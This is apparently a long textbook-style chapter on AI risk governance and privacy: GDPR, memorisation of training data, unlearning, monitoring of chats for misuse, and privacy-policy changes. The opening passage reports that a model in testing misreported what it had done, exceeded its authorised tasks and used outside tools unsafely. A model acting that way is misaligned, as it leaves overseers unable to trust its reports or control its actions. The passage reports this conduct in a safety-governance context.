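In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scrapping its October launch. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the new model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

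The model had become better at finishing difficult work, which may be part of the problem. An assistant needs some persistence to be useful, but one that never gives up may ignore a limit the user has set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company planned to investigate what caused the decline.

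This is fairly strong evidence that a safety team's findings can stop a valuable release. The problem was the model's behaviour, so a policy based only on capability could have missed it. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, after it reached the Critical level.

The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI's standard is the right one. The company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and Jain described the standard in words rather than as a pass mark. OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Outsiders could best judge what the delay achieved by comparing both versions' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

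### Fixed in advance or left open

Stelling and colleagues found that developers often promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. Outsiders then can't judge whether a company is prepared until the dangerous model exists, when the company has the most to lose from a strict standard. OpenAI was in this position with Astra. Its 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified, and OpenAI described them in September 2026, two days before it published Astra's system card.

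Developers also have good reason to leave methods open in their policies. Researchers don't yet agree on which safeguards work, so a rule that requires a particular one can preserve a mistake. A policy that named sandboxing as the solution in 2025 might have looked adequate until July 2026, when the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to conclude that it couldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Staff may also keep spending money on an obsolete control because the policy still requires it.

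OpenAI's leaders have proposed a compromise, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would agree on capability limits and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This would set when a company must provide evidence but let it choose its methods. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced, and OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the main measure it suggests, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies.

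When a company can measure a result, its policy can set the result and leave the method open. The email company's policy should set the limit of one disclosure a month and the way to test it, and let engineers replace the filter whenever they find a better one. Nobody can measure a model's chance of escaping its developer's control in the same way, so for that risk a policy should also set some minimum precautions, such as training without live internet access, and require the board's approval before anyone relaxes them.

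## How personal data is handled inside the company

Most of the email assistant's controls work by reading people's mail. The filter scans every incoming message, a fixed rule searches outgoing messages for account numbers, and engineers keep logs to find out why the filter or the rule failed. Controls that protect users from criminals can therefore leave the company with another copy of users' emails. The company and its figures are invented.

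### From collection to deletion

Personal data can go wrong at many points inside a developer:

| Where the data is | What can go wrong | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped training data | The model learns facts about people who never dealt with the company | Exclude certain sites, filter the rest, remove duplicates |
| Prompts and uploads | Users paste in other people's secrets | Collect only what the task needs; keep it out of training |
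| Outputs | The assistant tells one person something about another, or invents it | Output filters and leak tests |
| Stored memory | An old detail turns up in the wrong setting | Let users see and delete entries |
| Human review | A reviewer recognises or copies what they read | Mask names; limit and log access |
| Safety monitoring | The system flags innocent conversations and keeps them | Separate storage, automated checks first |
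| Retention | Old copies leak, or somebody finds a new use for them | Automatic deletion dates |
| Deletion | Copies survive in backups, logs or a trained model | An inventory of copies, checked after each deletion |

Scraping, the automated copying of web pages, collects data about people who usually don't know about it. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines advise developers to set precise criteria before they collect anything, to leave out sites that typically hold certain kinds of data, and to filter what they have collected. The choice of sites matters more than the filtering, because a filter can easily find a phone number but will have more trouble with a sentence about a neighbour who has started chemotherapy.

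Users supply the rest of the personal data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that people can reveal more in a chat than they would in a form or search box, and that they also upload documents, images and recordings. Developers increasingly let chatbots remember names, places and family members for later conversations.

Deletion often fails because nobody knows where all the copies of the data are. When a user of the email assistant closes her account, the company has to find her mail in the search index, the logs, the backups and any sample that the risk team exported for a test.

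### Minimisation, purpose and legal basis

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what a company may do at each of these points. Data minimisation allows it to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Purpose limitation requires it to state that purpose when it collects the data and not to use the data later for an incompatible one. King and colleagues give an example of developers treating purpose loosely. When ChatGPT users shared a chat with other people, OpenAI put it on the web where search engines could index it. The company withdrew the feature after a public backlash.

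A company also needs a legal basis to process personal data. The GDPR recognises six, including consent and contract. The email company has a contract with its users, but not with the friend who wrote to one of them about her cancer treatment, and she has not consented either. The company would probably rely on "legitimate interests" to process her message. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three conditions for this. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The company must need the data to pursue that interest and have no less intrusive way to do so. The person's interests and rights must not override the company's interest.

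That last step depends partly on what the friend can reasonably expect. She expects the recipient to read her letter, perhaps with the help of software, but she doesn't expect an AI company to train a model on it. Legitimate interests could therefore cover a summary the user asked for, but not training on the same text. The friend also has a right to object, though she can hardly use it if nobody has told her the assistant exists.

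Her illness is harder to deal with, because health information belongs to the "special categories" of data that a company is banned from processing unless it has an exception as well as a legal basis. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Almost every inbox contains such an item. The EDPB suggests that an earlier judgment may help developers who pick up sensitive data incidentally while scraping, provided they take measures to prevent its collection and spread. An email company that opens whole mailboxes on purpose would struggle to call the sensitive data in them incidental, so its lawyers need to settle the point before launch.

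### An impact assessment for the email assistant

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The email assistant clearly needs one, because it applies new technology to health information on a large scale. A company that decides it doesn't need an assessment should still record why, because the EDPB tells regulators to ask for that decision too.

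The assessment starts by describing the data, what it is used for and how it moves through the company. The assistant has 40,000 users, and each mailbox holds messages from about 200 people. That makes up to 8,000,000 correspondents, or somewhat fewer if many of them write to several users. Article 35 covers risks to the correspondents as well as the users, though only the users are customers.

The team then asks whether each use is necessary and proportionate. In the original design, the logs keep the full text of every task for a year, or 24,000,000 texts at 2,000,000 tasks a month. Engineers say they need the logs to repair faults, but they need the text only of the roughly 2 per cent of tasks that failed, and only for the 14 days it usually takes to find the cause. Limiting the logs to those texts takes almost nothing from the engineers and leaves about 19,000 texts in the logs at any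 time, less than a thousandth of the original number.

The team must then assess the risks from the point of view of the people affected. The friend's illness could become known in three ways. A criminal could obtain her letter through hidden instructions, or break into the logs. Or the user could ask the assistant to tell a book group that her friend will miss the next meeting, and the assistant could add the reason to be helpful. This last case requires no attacker and may be the most common.

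For each risk, the team chooses measures to reduce it and estimates how much risk remains. Keeping shorter logs, for example, limits the damage from a break-in. For the book group, the team instructs the assistant not to include health details from one person's letter in a message to someone else unless the user asks, then tests the instruction on several hundred drafts.

The data protection officer, an independent adviser whom the GDPR requires many companies to appoint, comments on the assessment. The company must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". It could ask a patients' group and a panel of people who don't use the product, since it can't write to all 8 million correspondents.

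If a high risk remains after these steps, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before it starts. The company must also review the assessment when the risk changes. Impact assessments have the same weakness as safety cases, because the people who want to launch often write them. The log example shows why they can still be worth doing, since nobody had a strong reason to keep 24,000,000 texts or had been asked to give one.

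### How a model repeats its training data

A language model learns by adjusting its weights to better predict the next piece of text. If the same phone number follows the same name in many documents, the model can improve its predictions by, in effect, storing the number in its weights. Someone who later types the right prompt may get the model to output the number.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) measured how often GPT-J-6B, an older open model, reveals email addresses from its training data. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with only an email header whose "From", "To" and "Subject" lines were blank. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from a collection of the energy company Enron's emails in the training data. That is about one for every 13 prompts, without any special access or skill. The researchers counted only addresses found in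 the training data, because a model asked for an address will nearly always write something that looks like one.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring evidence. The researchers tested three models in 32 languages by prompting them with the text that came just before an email address or phone number in their training data. The largest model completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. In most of those cases the prompt nearly revealed the answer, for example by containing the person's name or a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers left out prompts with strong hints, the success rate fell almost to zero.

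Repetition may explain much of the difference. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into training data between 0 and 256 times and tried to extract them. With 16 copies, a model with 8 billion weights filled in a missing detail almost every time if the attacker already knew the person's other details, but much less often if the attacker knew only the name. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization when the training data was larger. In smaller models, memorization of biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, and it was strongest for those that appeared only in the last quarter.

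These results support removing duplicates from training data and, if a developer uses sensitive material at all, using it early in training. They also suggest caution about user chats, which developers often use to adapt a model after its main training, although Wei and colleagues tested only the main training. None of the three studies measured a current frontier model. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise text from fewer copies, so low memorisation rates in small models are weak evidence about large ones.

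A model can also reveal personal information that it never memorised. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested what GPT-4o produced about 303 ordinary EU residents. The model got 11 of 50 personal attributes right at least 60 per cent of the time, including gender, hair colour and sexual orientation. Guessing could explain some of these results, since a first name usually indicates gender, and a model that guessed "heterosexual" for everyone would easily pass 60 per cent. But a guess, right or wrong, can hurt someone as much as a memorised fact.

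### Why deletion does not reach the model

Suppose the email company had trained its model on the friend's letter and she asked for its removal. Deleting the file would keep the letter out of the next model. It would do nothing to the present one, because training works by a long series of small corrections:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the prediction error on the current text rises fastest, given the old weights. Training on the letter shifts a great many weights slightly, and every later correction starts from weights that the letter has already changed. The model has no entry for the letter that could be erased, and subtracting the letter's own correction wouldn't undo its effect on the millions of corrections that followed.

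Retraining the model without the letter is the sure remedy, but it is far too expensive for a single request. Researchers are working on "unlearning", which edits a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a text. Staufer and Morehouse report that these methods are still hard to scale, that it is hard to prove the information is gone, and that the methods remain vulnerable to attacks that recover it. An output filter can block the friend's name, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter. Clearing a chatbot's stored memory doesn't help either, because it deletes only what the application saved and doesn't change the weights.

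Regulators can order companies to delete more than a single record. According to King and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they trained on it, though by 2025 it had taken no such action against a large language model developer. A company that records which data went into each model would at least know which models it might have to delete. Keeping private mail out of training is cheaper than any of these remedies.

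### When a model counts as anonymous

If a model holds no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, so developers would like to call their models anonymous. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB in 2024 whether they could, and the EDPB answered in Opinion 28/2024 that it depends on the model. Regulators should accept the claim only if the likelihood that somebody could extract the personal data of anyone in the training data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that somebody could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

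This test is demanding because it must hold "for any person". Luo and colleagues' low averages wouldn't satisfy it, because a model could protect almost everyone's data and still output the address of one person whose details appeared on hundreds of pages. The opinion also covers inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred, so a developer can't pass the test by showing that the output is only a guess.

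Developers have to supply evidence for their claims. Regulators can examine how a company chose its sources, what personal data it removed, which training methods it used and how well the model resisted attacks. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. A model available on the open internet may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use. If the documents don't support the developer's claims, the regulator can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, regardless of what the model contains.

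If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is truly anonymous, the breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. If the model still holds personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the breach affects later use, and another company should appropriately check how the developer trained the model before deploying it. For example, an email company that buys its model needs to ask the supplier how it was trained.

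The EDPB has since begun to replace the 2014 guidance that underlies part of the opinion. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* summarises the three criteria in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026): nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to a record elsewhere, or draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. Data that fails any of these criteria needs further assessment. Developers should expect to do that assessment, because language models are designed to draw inferences.

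Following a court judgment of September 2025, the draft treats anonymity as relative, so the same data can be personal for a hospital that holds the key to the names and anonymous for a researcher who doesn't. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), this doesn't extend to a supplier that handles data on a client's instructions. If the email company runs its assistant on a law firm's instructions, it can't remove the names from the firm's mail and train on it as anonymous data while the firm can still tell who wrote it.

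The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the final text may differ. The European Commission had proposed adding a similar relative test to the GDPR, but Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* reports that the member states' compromise text dropped it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has continued to supervise AI products, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls.

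### Reading conversations to catch misuse

A developer that wants to stop people from using its model to plan attacks has to look at what they type. It also has to keep some of those chats, because a careful attacker can split a plan into harmless-looking questions over several weeks. Without the earlier chats, investigators can't connect the questions or work out after an incident what the model contributed. EU law can allow this. Opinion 28/2024 lists improving threat detection as an example of an interest that may be legitimate, though the company must still show that it needs the data and has weighed the effect on users.

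Privacy matters partly because, when dangerous conversations are rare, even an excellent classifier flags far more innocent ones. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000,000 conversations a month, 100 of which involve real plans for violence (these figures are also invented). An automated classifier that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the others will still flag about 10,000 innocent conversations. If staff read everything it flags, they will read about 105 innocent conversations for each dangerous one. Many will come from novelists, nurses and people in distress, who may stop confiding in a chatbot once they learn that staff read flagged conversations. The company will also have a store of its most sensitive conversations, which thieves, litigants and governments may want.

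Developers differ in what leads them to review or keep a chat. At Google, human reviewers read some Gemini conversations, and the company keeps any chat a reviewer has accessed for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the company could keep a chat flagged by its automated classifier for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that a small trained team would review chats in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police.

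Keeping chats because they were flagged preserves evidence that investigators may need later, but it can also keep thousands of false alarms for years. A fairer rule would delete a chat soon after a reviewer clears it. Protection also depends on who has access. A chat that only two trained people can open for two years, with every access logged, may be safer than one that any engineer can search for a month.

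Companies can reduce the number of innocent chats that staff read by adding a second automated check before human review. Suppose 10,000 chats are flagged each month, and the second check keeps 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and discards 95 per cent of the innocent ones. If the two checks make different mistakes, staff will see about 90 dangerous chats and 500 innocent ones, and will miss about five dangerous ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A company could reasonably have people read all 10,000 chats when looking for help with a biological weapon, but leave spam entirely to software.

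The conflict between risk management and privacy is sometimes only apparent. The email company's risk team asks to read 10,000 real letters a month to find attacks that the filter missed. About four such attacks succeed each month among 2,000,000 tasks, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.02 of them on average, and staff would have to read strangers' letters for about four years to find one. The test emails that the company already sends itself measure the filter far better without exposing anyone's letters. The company has no such substitute when it needs to catch a user who is planning an attack, because it has to find that particular person.

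Any data a company keeps for safety should stay in a separate store that product and advertising teams can't open. Users have some reason to accept that a company may read a threatening message to prevent a killing, but much less reason if the company later uses that message to train its next model.

### Privacy in the risk register

The email company's register already has a row for people who never used the service. The impact assessment adds the book group, which needs its own row because the fault lies in how the assistant writes. The head of data infrastructure can't fix that, so the head of the email product should own the row. Each row should cite the relevant page of the assessment, so that a change in one prompts a review of the other.

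Many companies leave privacy to a legal team. They have decent reasons, since the law is complicated and the data protection officer must be independent. Under the GDPR, nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, and the officer may not hold duties that conflict with it. The officer therefore fits naturally in the second line and can challenge a risk owner, but is badly placed to be one.

When the legal team works alone, the company loses track of how its controls affect each other. The legal team may cut log retention to 14 days without knowing that the security team usually takes 20 days to notice an attack. The security team may then extend it again without telling the legal team. Engineers may connect the assistant to bank accounts while the impact assessment still describes a product that only handles mail.

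The board's figures can also mislead. Its limit of one disclosure a month covers only successful hidden instructions and messages sent to the wrong person. If a thief broke into the logs and took 19,000 texts without sending a hostile email, the company would still appear to be within that limit. This could happen even if a lawyer had correctly confirmed that the logs comply with the GDPR and an engineer that the filter meets its target.

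## What the privacy policy says and how it is kept accurate

After its impact assessment, the email company cut the time it keeps logs from a year to 14 days. If nobody edits the privacy policy, customers will still read that logs are kept for a year, which does little harm. But if the policy promised 14 days and the security team later extended the period to 30, the company would be breaking a public promise without anyone having decided to. As before, the company and its figures are invented.

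### What the law requires a policy to cover

The EU's GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) shape most of what chatbot companies publish about personal data. The CCPA is the nearest US equivalent to the GDPR, and King and colleagues describe it as the country's most comprehensive privacy law. It relies more on disclosure and on rights that people can use after a company collects their data, and it doesn't require the company to find a legal basis first.

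| Subject | EU (GDPR) | California (CCPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The company's name and contact details, and those of its data protection officer if it has one | A contact for questions |
| What data, and from where | Categories and source, when the data comes from somebody other than the person | Categories collected in the past 12 months, with the sources of each |
| Why | Each purpose and its legal basis | The business purpose for collecting, selling or sharing the data |
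| Who receives it | Recipients, and any transfer outside the EU | Third parties that receive it |
| How long | The period, or how the company sets it | The same, in a notice at the time of collection |
| Rights | To see, correct, delete, move or restrict the data, object to its use, withdraw consent and complain to a regulator | To see, correct and delete the data, stop its sale or sharing, limit the use of sensitive information, and get equal treatment after using these rights |
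| Review | No fixed interval | At least every 12 months |

Neither law separately requires a company to say whether it trains its models on users' chats, which is what many users most want to know. Under the GDPR, training is a purpose, so a company must name it and give the legal basis. In California, it falls under business purposes, and a company may try to cover it with a phrase like "improving our services". King and colleagues found nothing about AI training in Amazon's written privacy policies. They learned of it from a notice inside the company's chatbot, Nova.

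California's list of sensitive information includes the contents of emails, so the email company handles sensitive information whenever the assistant opens a message. Customers can tell the company to use this information only as needed to provide the service.

The GDPR also requires the company to inform people whose data it gets from someone else, such as the friend with cancer. The company can publish the information instead if informing each person would take disproportionate effort, as it would with millions of correspondents. Anthropic publishes a document of this kind, which it renamed from "Notice on Model Training" to "Non-User Privacy Policy" in 2025, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). The friend has no reason to look for such a page, though. The email company could at least reach the people its assistant writes to by adding a short line with a link to every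 message the assistant sends.

### Six American developers in May 2025

King and colleagues studied the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They began with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to anything about the chatbot. They also opened new accounts to collect the documents a new user would see. In total, they gathered 28 documents.

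The researchers labelled the passages by hand because they didn't consider language models reliable enough for this work. They took their categories mainly from the CCPA, with some from the GDPR, and added new ones for subjects such as training data. A second member of the team reviewed each person's labels.

The method shows what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company would look worse than it is if it trained on less data than its policy allows, and better than it is if it secretly broke its policy.

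All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because it comes from the notice in Nova. The six include Anthropic, which still required users to opt in when the researchers collected the policies but announced a change before they published. Companies generally don't train on business customers' chats by default, so a person's chats may be used for training at home but not at work.

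Defaults matter because most people never change them. King and colleagues also criticise the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think makes users feel guilty about refusing. A label such as "Use my chats for training" would describe the choice without steering users towards one answer.

The companies kept chats for very different periods. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, which users could change to three or 36 months. Meta kept information for as long as necessary to provide its products, meet legal duties or protect its own or others' interests. No outsider could check whether Meta followed this rule. In their table, King and colleagues mark Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but they also write that every developer seemed to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

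Companies also differed in how they handled children's data. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, but didn't verify age at sign-up. Microsoft accepted teenagers but excluded their chats from training, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. King and colleagues inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on older children's chats, because they found no separate rules for them. The lack of separate rules is weak evidence of what the companies did, and the paper is inconsistent about whether Amazon let teenagers have accounts at all. Still, a policy doesn't properly inform parents if they have to infer whether their children's chats are used for training.

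Even a careful reader of the main privacy policy could miss important practices, because nearly every company described some of them only in secondary documents such as help pages. For OpenAI, the researchers needed six documents: the main policy, an addendum on data processing and four pages of frequently asked questions. Most companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary documents.

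King and colleagues want the main policy to contain everything the other documents disclose. This would make it longer, but a customer would know which document to read, and one change notice would cover it all.

### The comparison in September 2026

Engadget compared the main consumer chatbots again in September 2026. Its comparison adds Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, and leaves out Amazon:

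| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | How to refuse | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Account setting | Temporary chats stay out of training, and OpenAI deletes them after 30 days |
| Claude | On unless the user declines | Account setting | Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if training is on, 30 days if it is off |
| Gemini | On by default | "Keep Activity" setting | Refusing also turns off chat history; Google still keeps each chat for 72 hours |
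| Copilot | On for conversation activity, off for voice | Two account settings | Microsoft can still use chats for advertising and general product improvement |
| Grok | On by default, including public posts on X | Account setting | Refusing covers future training only |
| Meta AI | On | No way to refuse in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU | Meta has also used chats to target advertising since December 2025 |

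All six developers now train on user data by default, including Anthropic, which had resisted doing so in May 2025. King and colleagues found that Microsoft might train on voice data, but by September 2026 it did so only if users turned that on. Meta offers Europeans a way to object to training that it doesn't offer Americans, which suggests how much the law matters.

Engadget notes that companies can still use older chats after a user opts out of training, and that opting out does not delete them. Someone who wants to keep an old conversation out of training should also delete it. Anthropic, for example, promises not to use deleted conversations in future training.

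### How the documents have grown

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, traced how developers' privacy policies changed over several years. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect 74 versions of policies and 115 other documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. They left out Google's and Meta's main policies, which cover far more than AI, so the 74 versions come from the other nine developers.

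To find what had changed, the researchers split each version into sentences and ignored those that matched the previous version exactly. They paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. If the similarity score was above 0.5, they counted the old sentence as modified, and otherwise as deleted. They counted new sentences left unpaired as additions. This produced 3,463 edits, or roughly 50 for each new version, and most were additions. Two researchers sorted the edits by subject and agreed on 92.8 per cent of them before discussing the rest.

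The chatbot policies averaged 3,346 words, about 5 per cent more than policies for popular software in 2018 (about 3,200 words) and about 54 per cent more than the average policy for ordinary software in 2019. The second comparison probably overstates the growth, because popular software already had longer policies.

Tao and colleagues measured difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

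grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The median score rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, which puts the text at the level of the later years of university. The median for ordinary software policies was 13.2 in 2019. A lower score may not mean that readers better understand where their data goes. Under the formula, a policy with 25 words per sentence and 1.75 syllables per word scores 14.8. Shortening its sentences to 15 words while keeping the same vocabulary would lower the score to 10.9.

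To measure vagueness, the researchers counted sentences with at least one word from a published list of obfuscating words, such as "might" or "sometimes". The share of such sentences peaked at 81 per cent in 2023 and fell to 75 per cent in 2025, compared with 72 per cent for ordinary software in 2021. These words are sometimes accurate. A company that shares data only when a court orders it to can truthfully write that it "may" share data, but the word is a problem when it describes something the company does every day.

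Individual edits are sometimes more informative than the averages. Mistral, a French developer, once claimed to use "best practices" to filter personal data and later changed this to "good practices". OpenAI removed the word "may" from a sentence about aggregating data in its European policy, then put it back, so someone who read only the latest version would not know that the company had made the firmer statement.

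Tao and colleagues also found that xAI's and Alibaba's policies had a passage about user feedback that closely resembled Anthropic's. Copying can save money and spread good wording, but a lawyer who copies a competitor's sentence also copies a claim about how the competitor's product works, and somebody has to check whether that claim is true of the lawyer's own company.

### Product launches, regulators and the Italian case

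Most edits concerned data that companies collect themselves, and many others concerned people in particular regions. Tao and colleagues compared the dates of new versions with those of 18 product releases and actions by regulators. They found many matches but treat them as correlations.

Some changes to privacy policies were probably prompted by a product launch or a regulator's action. In December 2023, around the launch of its product, Mistral replaced a statement that it collected no private or customer data with a description of the data it did collect. Changes like this usually came at about the same time as the launch, while changes that followed a regulator's action took longer. For example, xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' data to train Grok.

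The best-known regulatory case began in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. About a month later, OpenAI expanded its privacy policy to explain its legal bases and added notices on model training and children's consent. It also published separate documents on opting out and on how it develops its models. The changes covered subjects similar to those in the regulator's complaint, so the ban very probably prompted at least some of them.

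The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that it had processed personal data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to inform people properly. OpenAI appealed, so the penalty is not settled, and the decision is better evidence of what a regulator expects than of what the courts will uphold. The ban had changed what users could read and what they could refuse well before the fine.

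### Updating the policy along with the product

Any change to a product should trigger a review of the privacy policy, as should a new supplier or a new legal duty. For example, if the email company plans to connect its assistant to customers' bank accounts on 16 January 2027, the product team must report the plan before engineers build the connection. A review triggered by a legal change needs its own deadline, because there is no launch date by which the company has to decide.

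The privacy team starts with the data inventory, the company's list of what personal data it holds, where and why. The team adds account balances, payments and the names of payees, as well as the supplier that connects the assistant to the banks. It also finds a problem the engineers had not considered, which is that a payment to a cancer clinic reveals as much as the friend's letter did.

The team then rechecks the legal basis for each use. The contract with a customer covers paying a bill when she asks, but not studying her spending to sell her other products, so the company drops that idea. The team also updates the impact assessment.

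Next, the company must change the policy text, the settings and the internal systems together. In the new text, it promises that customers can disconnect their bank at any time and that it won't train on bank data. The product therefore needs a working disconnect button, and the training system needs a rule that excludes the data. If the company published the text on Monday and added the rule on Thursday, its policy could be false for three days.

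Anthropic had to do similar drafting in 2026 as Claude became able to act in other companies' apps. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, the new policy warns that Claude's outputs may have effects elsewhere, such as "sending communications" and "modifying files". When a user connects another service, that service receives data directly and handles it under its own policy. Some connections can stay active until the user turns them off. An email company could use much of this as a checklist.

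The same policy makes users responsible for having the right to share whatever they give Claude access to. That is reasonable for a confidential work file, but it helps much less with an inbox, because hardly anyone will ask 200 correspondents for permission before connecting it. An email company that included the same term in its policy would still have its own duties to those correspondents under the GDPR.

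To keep the text accurate between reviews, the email company gives an owner and a test to each factual promise in the policy:

| Promise | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| We delete the text of failed tasks after 14 days | Head of data infrastructure | A daily search for older text |
| We do not train on your messages or bank data | Head of research | A check of the sources for each training run |
| You can disconnect your bank at any time | Head of the email product | A weekly attempt from a test account |

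If the security team extended the logs to 30 days, the daily search would find the first overdue text on the fifteenth day. The company could then delete the text or change the policy openly. Vague promises, such as Meta's sentence on retention, can't be tested this way, which is another reason to avoid them.

Before launch, the company briefs its support staff, because customers will ask them about the bank connection. It also saves the old policy with its start and end dates and a summary of the changes. Engineers need this archive because different promises may cover a message from March and one from November, and they can't keep the older promise if they don't know what it was. The company should therefore label stored data with the version of the policy that applied when it collected the data.

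### Telling users or asking them

In an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train on users' chats unless they opted in, reported the material, or had a chat flagged for safety review. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they declined, and keep those chats for five years instead of 30 days.

This took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's change log, which shows that the company first chose 28 September and then moved the date. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also give the October date. The new terms applied sooner to anyone who accepted them sooner. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, gave the date as 25 September, while Engadget gives 28 September as the deadline for users to decide.

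Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). After 8 October they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Requiring a decision gives users more say than adding a switch to a menu. The terms covered only new or resumed chats, so they did not apply to chats that users never reopened. But resuming an old chat, even to ask one more question, would apparently bring that chat under the new terms.

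The choice is also narrower than Anthropic's summary of it. In its change log for July 2026, the company tells users that they can control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models. But according to the policy text that ConductAtlas recorded, even after users opt out, Anthropic will still use conversations that they report or that its systems flag for safety review. This safety exception may well be justified, and it existed before 2025, but the summary should mention it because most people will read only the summary.

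In an email dated 30 April 2026, OpenAI told users in the United States that it now shared limited data with advertising partners to promote its own products elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. OpenAI says this data includes cookie identifiers, internet addresses, scrambled versions of email addresses and phone numbers, and details such as whether someone has signed up for the free version. It doesn't share chats or uploaded files with these partners. Some state laws class the practice as targeted advertising, so users have a right to refuse.

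WIRED found the sharing switched on in two free accounts but not for paying users. Two accounts are too few to show how the setting works for everyone, but the finding is consistent with The Decoder's report that OpenAI turned on marketing cookies by default for free users. Advertisers may also send data to OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* quotes a new passage that allows them to share what people bought from them, so that OpenAI can measure how well its ads work.

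OpenAI emailed its users about the sharing only after it had begun. Anthropic published its next major privacy policy update on 8 June 2026, a month before it took effect, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. That gave people time to change a setting or leave. OpenAI could not have relied on the same default in the EU, where companies generally need consent before they use marketing cookies.

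American law also limits quiet changes. King and colleagues trace the Federal Trade Commission's power over privacy policies partly to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Commission can require companies to disclose how they use data and to keep to what they disclosed. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data more freely, for example for training, and to disclose this only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to their terms.

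The Commission holds that a company needs people's express consent before it uses data it has already collected in a way materially different from what it promised. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. The company had rented out customer details that it had promised not to share, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to data it already held. In 2023 the Commission acted against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had rewritten its policy to allow wider sharing of data it had already collected. A staff warning doesn't bind a court, and new leadership could enforce the principle less eagerly, but the past cases give companies good reason to take it seriously.

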